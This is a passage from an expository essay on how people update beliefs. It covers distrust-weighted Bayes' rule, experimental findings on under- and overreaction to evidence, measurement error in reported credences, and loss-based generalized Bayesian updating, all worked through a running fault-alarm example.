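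A person may also think in coarser categories than the analyst does. *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating* (Minardi and Savochkin, 2016) describes an investor in a firm that will pay a dividend of $4, $2 or $1 a share. She pays for an option that is worthless unless the dividend is $4, so she thinks $4 is possible. But when the firm reports low profits at mid-year, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. The analyst thinks she has updated badly, because he knows that low profits can mean either weak demand or a costly expansion that will lead to the $4 dividend. She may instead treat low profits as bad news, without distinguishing the two cases. Minardi and Savochkin show how to recover her categories from her preferences before and after the news. Their theory can still be tested, since it implies that she must think $4 possible after some other report, such as one of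 high profits.

### Updating on a signal that one doesn't quite trust

Noor and Yang keep Bayes' rule but relax the assumption that people believe what they are told about the evidence. Their condition that only the ratios of the stated chances matter looks compelling. If a factory connected its fault alarm only on mornings when a coin landed heads, the alarm would sound less often but would be equally good evidence of a fault.

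The condition is less compelling for someone who doubts the source. Noor and Yang imagine a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. The message is probably genuine if the sibling texts all the time, but it may make a person suspect a scam if the sibling hardly ever texts. This can happen even if the stated chance of a request from a sibling in need, divided by the stated chance from one who isn't, is the same in both cases.

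Noor and Yang drop the condition and keep the others. They prove that the person must then update as if she gave weight τ to the stated chances, σ, and weight 1 − τ to an alternative account of the signals, ρ:

Q(H) = P(H) × [τσ(E|H) + (1 − τ)ρ(E|H)] / Σ_K P(K) × [τσ(E|K) + (1 − τ)ρ(E|K)],

where K runs over all the hypotheses. They call τ her trust. The largest value of τ that fits her choices is unique, and if it is below 1, so is the alternative that goes with it.

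Suppose the engineer's trust is 0.5, and her alternative is that the alarm is junk and sounds half the time whatever the machine's condition. She then thinks that a faulty machine sets it off with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, and a working one with probability 0.5. After an alarm, her credence in a fault is

(0.4 × 0.625)/(0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25/0.55 = 5/11,

or about 0.45. An observer who takes the manufacturer's figures at face value expects 0.5 and calls her conservative, but she has conditioned correctly on her own opinion of the alarm. The alarm also raises her trust from 0.5 to 6/11, because it was a little more probable on the manufacturer's account than on the alternative.

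She looks just as cautious as the person who stops halfway between the prior and the conditioned posterior. The observer can tell the two apart by making the alarm ten times rarer, so that it sounds with probability 0.075 if the machine is faulty and 0.05 if it is working.

| Credence in a fault | After the usual alarm | After the rarer alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the stated chances | 0.50 | 0.50 |
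| Stops halfway | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trusts the stated chances by half | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The rarer alarm barely sways the distrustful engineer, because a junk alarm that sounds half the time now explains the noise much better. Her trust falls to about 0.11.

Distrust of an alarm's stated accuracy can also make people react too much. If someone has trust of 0.5 in the manufacturer's figures, and her alternative is that the alarm sounds exactly when the machine is faulty, her probability of a fault rises to 0.7 after an alarm. So the 0.7 that Lewis's bookmaker exploited could also come from someone who conditions but thinks the manufacturer understates the alarm's accuracy.

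The same formula produces a form of confirmation bias. For example, a student is confident in her research and half suspects that her adviser's judgement is less accurate than the adviser says. Bad feedback lowers her trust in the adviser, so it counts for less, and on average her confidence grows. Noor and Yang distinguish this from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence and both became surer of their positions. Under the formula, both camps can become surer only if they have different alternatives in mind.

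Under Shmaya and Yariv's result, distrust can excuse any single set of posteriors. Noor and Yang limit this excuse by requiring one level of trust and one alternative to fit a person's choices across many stated sets of chances. An observer can test this by changing the chances he tells her. Her choices then give him evidence about her opinion of the source, which matters to whether she is irrational, because the case for conditioning doesn't require her to believe the manufacturer.

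### Experiments with bags, urns and stories

Since 1980 experimenters have mostly summarised updating with an equation introduced by the economist David Grether:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. It is 1.5 for the engineer's alarm. A person who conditions on the stated chances has a = b = 1. She infers too little from the evidence if b is below 1 and neglects the base rate if a is below 1. In a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous, 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is about 41%, but many people answer 80%, which corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1.

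The distrustful engineer moves her odds from 2/3 to 5/6 after an alarm. With a fixed at 1, her b is 0.55. An observer can see the shortfall from the equation but can't tell whether it comes from bad arithmetic or doubt.

Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review found that inferring too little from evidence was by far the most common error. Its appendix covers more than 500 sets of experimental conditions, from 21 papers in which people inferred one of two states from one of two signals. In all of them, the signal had at least a 3/5 chance of matching the true state. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler noticed that this left weak signals almost unstudied. They found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. Much of the earlier consensus therefore reflected the signals experimenters had chosen.

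One explanation is that people start from a typical signal strength and adjust only part of the way to the one in front of them. If someone's typical signal is right 65% of the time and she adjusts halfway, she treats a 55% signal as 60% and a 90% signal as 77.5%, so she overreacts to the weak signal and underreacts to the strong one. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, develop this idea and support it with experiments. They add that the pattern can break down when people neglect several features of a problem at once, because neglecting one feature can make them too sensitive to another. People may then overreact to both weak and strong signals.

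How people update depends on the question they are asked as well as on the signal. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, had participants either infer an underlying state or forecast a future outcome from the same signals. Participants underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they revised forecasts. For someone who trusts the stated chances, the two answers have to be consistent. After an alarm, the engineer's credence in a fault is 0.5, so her probability of another alarm should be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, up from 0.6 before the alarm.

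Distrust could in principle produce such a gap. If she half suspects that the alarm is stuck and always sounds, hearing it once raises her credence in a fault only from 0.4 to 0.44, but raises her probability that it will sound again from 0.80 to 0.86. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts in the two tasks, which is harder to defend as conditioning on private opinions.

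Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, planned an experiment with 800 participants in four groups of 200. In each round, participants see a small sample of coloured balls drawn from one of two bags, picked at random. The proportions of colours in each bag are known. One group reports only how probable it is that the sample came from each bag. A second group also reports the chance of drawing that sample from each bag, a third is shown those chances instead of having to report them, and a fourth reports only those chances. This lets the experimenter tell errors in judging the evidence from errors in combining it with the prior.

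Tasks like this directly test whether only the ratio of the probabilities matters. If one bag is 60% red and the other 40% red, a single red ball has probability 0.6 from the first and 0.4 from the second. A sample of three red and two blue has probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.23. The ratio is 1.5 both times, so both samples should change a person's beliefs equally. Noor and Yang report that Saeed's participants updated less on average when the sample was less likely under both bags, as people who doubt the stated process would. But Saeed's questions were hypothetical and gave the contents of the bags, so participants had no particular person to distrust. They may just have found small probabilities hard to compare.

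A study by E. Hu (2026) tests whether people trust a stated process by comparing their beliefs after sequences of signals of different lengths. A person who doubts the process learns about it from each signal, so her updates change along the sequence. For example, each alarm should multiply a trusting engineer's odds by 1.5. If she thinks the alarm may be junk, the first multiplies them by 1.25 and the second by 1.3, since the first has made her a little surer that the alarm works. In Hu's experiment, 95% of participants behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the stated process. Complete confidence is a strict standard, though, so most people may have had only small doubts, and the result doesn't show that 95% of them broke Bayes' rule.

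People's confidence in their prior also affects how they update. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed participants a grid of black and white squares whose proportions represented the prior, and varied how long they could look at it. Those who looked longer were more confident, gave more weight to the prior and less to the signal, and fell further short of the Bayesian answer. In theory, uncertainty about which of several priors is right shouldn't affect the average posterior.

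People also don't seem to regard a posterior as a full summary of what they have learned. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics*, gave people a series of updating tasks, then asked whether they would rather rely on the posterior they had already reported or look at the old signals again when new information arrived. About 68% wanted to see the signals, and the preference was stronger among those less confident in their posterior. Looking again is sensible for someone who suspects that she miscalculated, though it wouldn't help someone who conditions without error.

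In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) told participants the chances of each signal and paid them for accurate reports. Some participants drew from an urn, while others followed a story in which some clues had no bearing on the answer. Those clues still moved people's beliefs systematically. A defender of conditioning can always suppose that participants thought the clues meant something, but this is a weak defence because they had been told the chances. Telling them is the kind of restriction that Shmaya and Yariv ask for.

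### How much could be measurement error

All these results rest on reported credences, and the binarized scoring rule alone can pull reports towards the centre. If two states are equally probable and a signal is right 80% of the time, a participant who conditions perfectly has a credence of 0.8 in the state the signal indicates. If she hedges and reports 0.7, Grether's equation gives her a b of 0.61, which looks like a serious failure to learn. Such payments could therefore cause a good part of the conservatism in experiments that use them. Chan and colleagues note that scoring rules can bias the beliefs people report.

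Random error has a different effect. When the prior in the equation is a report from an earlier round, noise in that report pulls the estimate of a towards zero. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true log odds and is unrelated to everything else, a person who conditions perfectly will appear to have a = 0.8. This may explain part of the apparent neglect of base rates, but it can't explain the neglect in the taxi problem, where the prior is stated.

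Some findings survive both problems. Hedging pulls a belief of 0.55 towards 0.5, so it can't explain why people infer too much from weak signals. It also can't by itself explain the effect of rare samples, since the correct posterior is the same for common and rare samples, though it might contribute if people hedge more when they are less sure of their answer. State-dependent utility doesn't explain these findings either. Someone who conditions passes the test whatever money is worth to her in each state, and money is presumably worth the same to a participant whichever bag the experimenter picked.

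There is good evidence that many people don't update on the chances they are told in the way Bayes' rule requires, but weaker evidence on how often this is a mistake. A participant who answers 80% in the taxi problem, then withdraws the answer when somebody shows her the calculation, has made an error by her own standards. Such errors give no reason to doubt the rule, however many people make them, just as common mistakes in long division give no reason to doubt arithmetic. The experiments would be relevant to whether people should follow the rule if participants understood the calculation, accepted the stated chances, and still stood by a different answer.

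### Updating by loss

Statisticians sometimes deliberately replace conditioning with another rule. When they don't trust any model of how the data arise, they choose a loss function and use it to score how badly each candidate does on the data. They then multiply each candidate's starting weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The number η, the learning rate, controls how fast the weights respond. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a candidate gave to the data, and η is 1, the result is ordinary conditioning.

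With the same loss and η = 0.5, an alarm multiplies the engineer's odds on a fault by √1.5, which raises her probability of a fault to 0.45. A statistician might choose this update to guard against a bad model, and an experimenter would record it as b = 0.5. Conditioning would also give this update if the alarm sounded about 69% of the time when the machine was faulty and 57% when it was working.

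*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that the weights can be reinterpreted as an ordinary posterior if and only if the loss, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the data, is the negative logarithm of a genuine probability for the data. Suppose that the policy of servicing the machine every week has a loss of 1 whatever happens, while the policy of leaving it alone has a loss of 3 in a week with an alarm and 1.5 in a week without. With η = 0.2 and a starting weight of 0.4 on servicing, that weight rises to about 0.50 after an alarm and 0.42 after silence. If an alarm and silence are the only possible data, a credence updated by conditioning cannot rise in both cases, because its expected value after the update must equal 0.4.

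McAlinn and Takanashi call such weights a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among actions. They distinguish it from a belief posterior, which is a credence given the evidence. The starting weights of a decision posterior are a default that needn't express any belief. McAlinn and Takanashi derive the formula from preferences too. In their account, a person wants a low expected loss but faces a penalty for moving away from her default. Under their assumptions, if unrelated problems must not affect each other's solutions, the penalty has to be relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the best rule is exponential.

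The penalty keeps the weights spread across policies. An expected-utility maximiser, who cares only about expected loss, would put all the weight on whichever policy had done best. The learning rate sets the size of the penalty. No probability model fixes this rate, so the statistician has to calibrate it separately.

Bayesians often compare two models by how probable each made the data, but that comparison also stops working here. Adding 5 to the loss of every policy leaves the weights unchanged but multiplies their total before rescaling by exp(−5η), so that total can't serve as evidence for one model over another. A weight of 0.5 on servicing also isn't a credence of 0.5 that the machine is faulty, so it gives the engineer no reason to sell a ticket on a fault for 50 cents.
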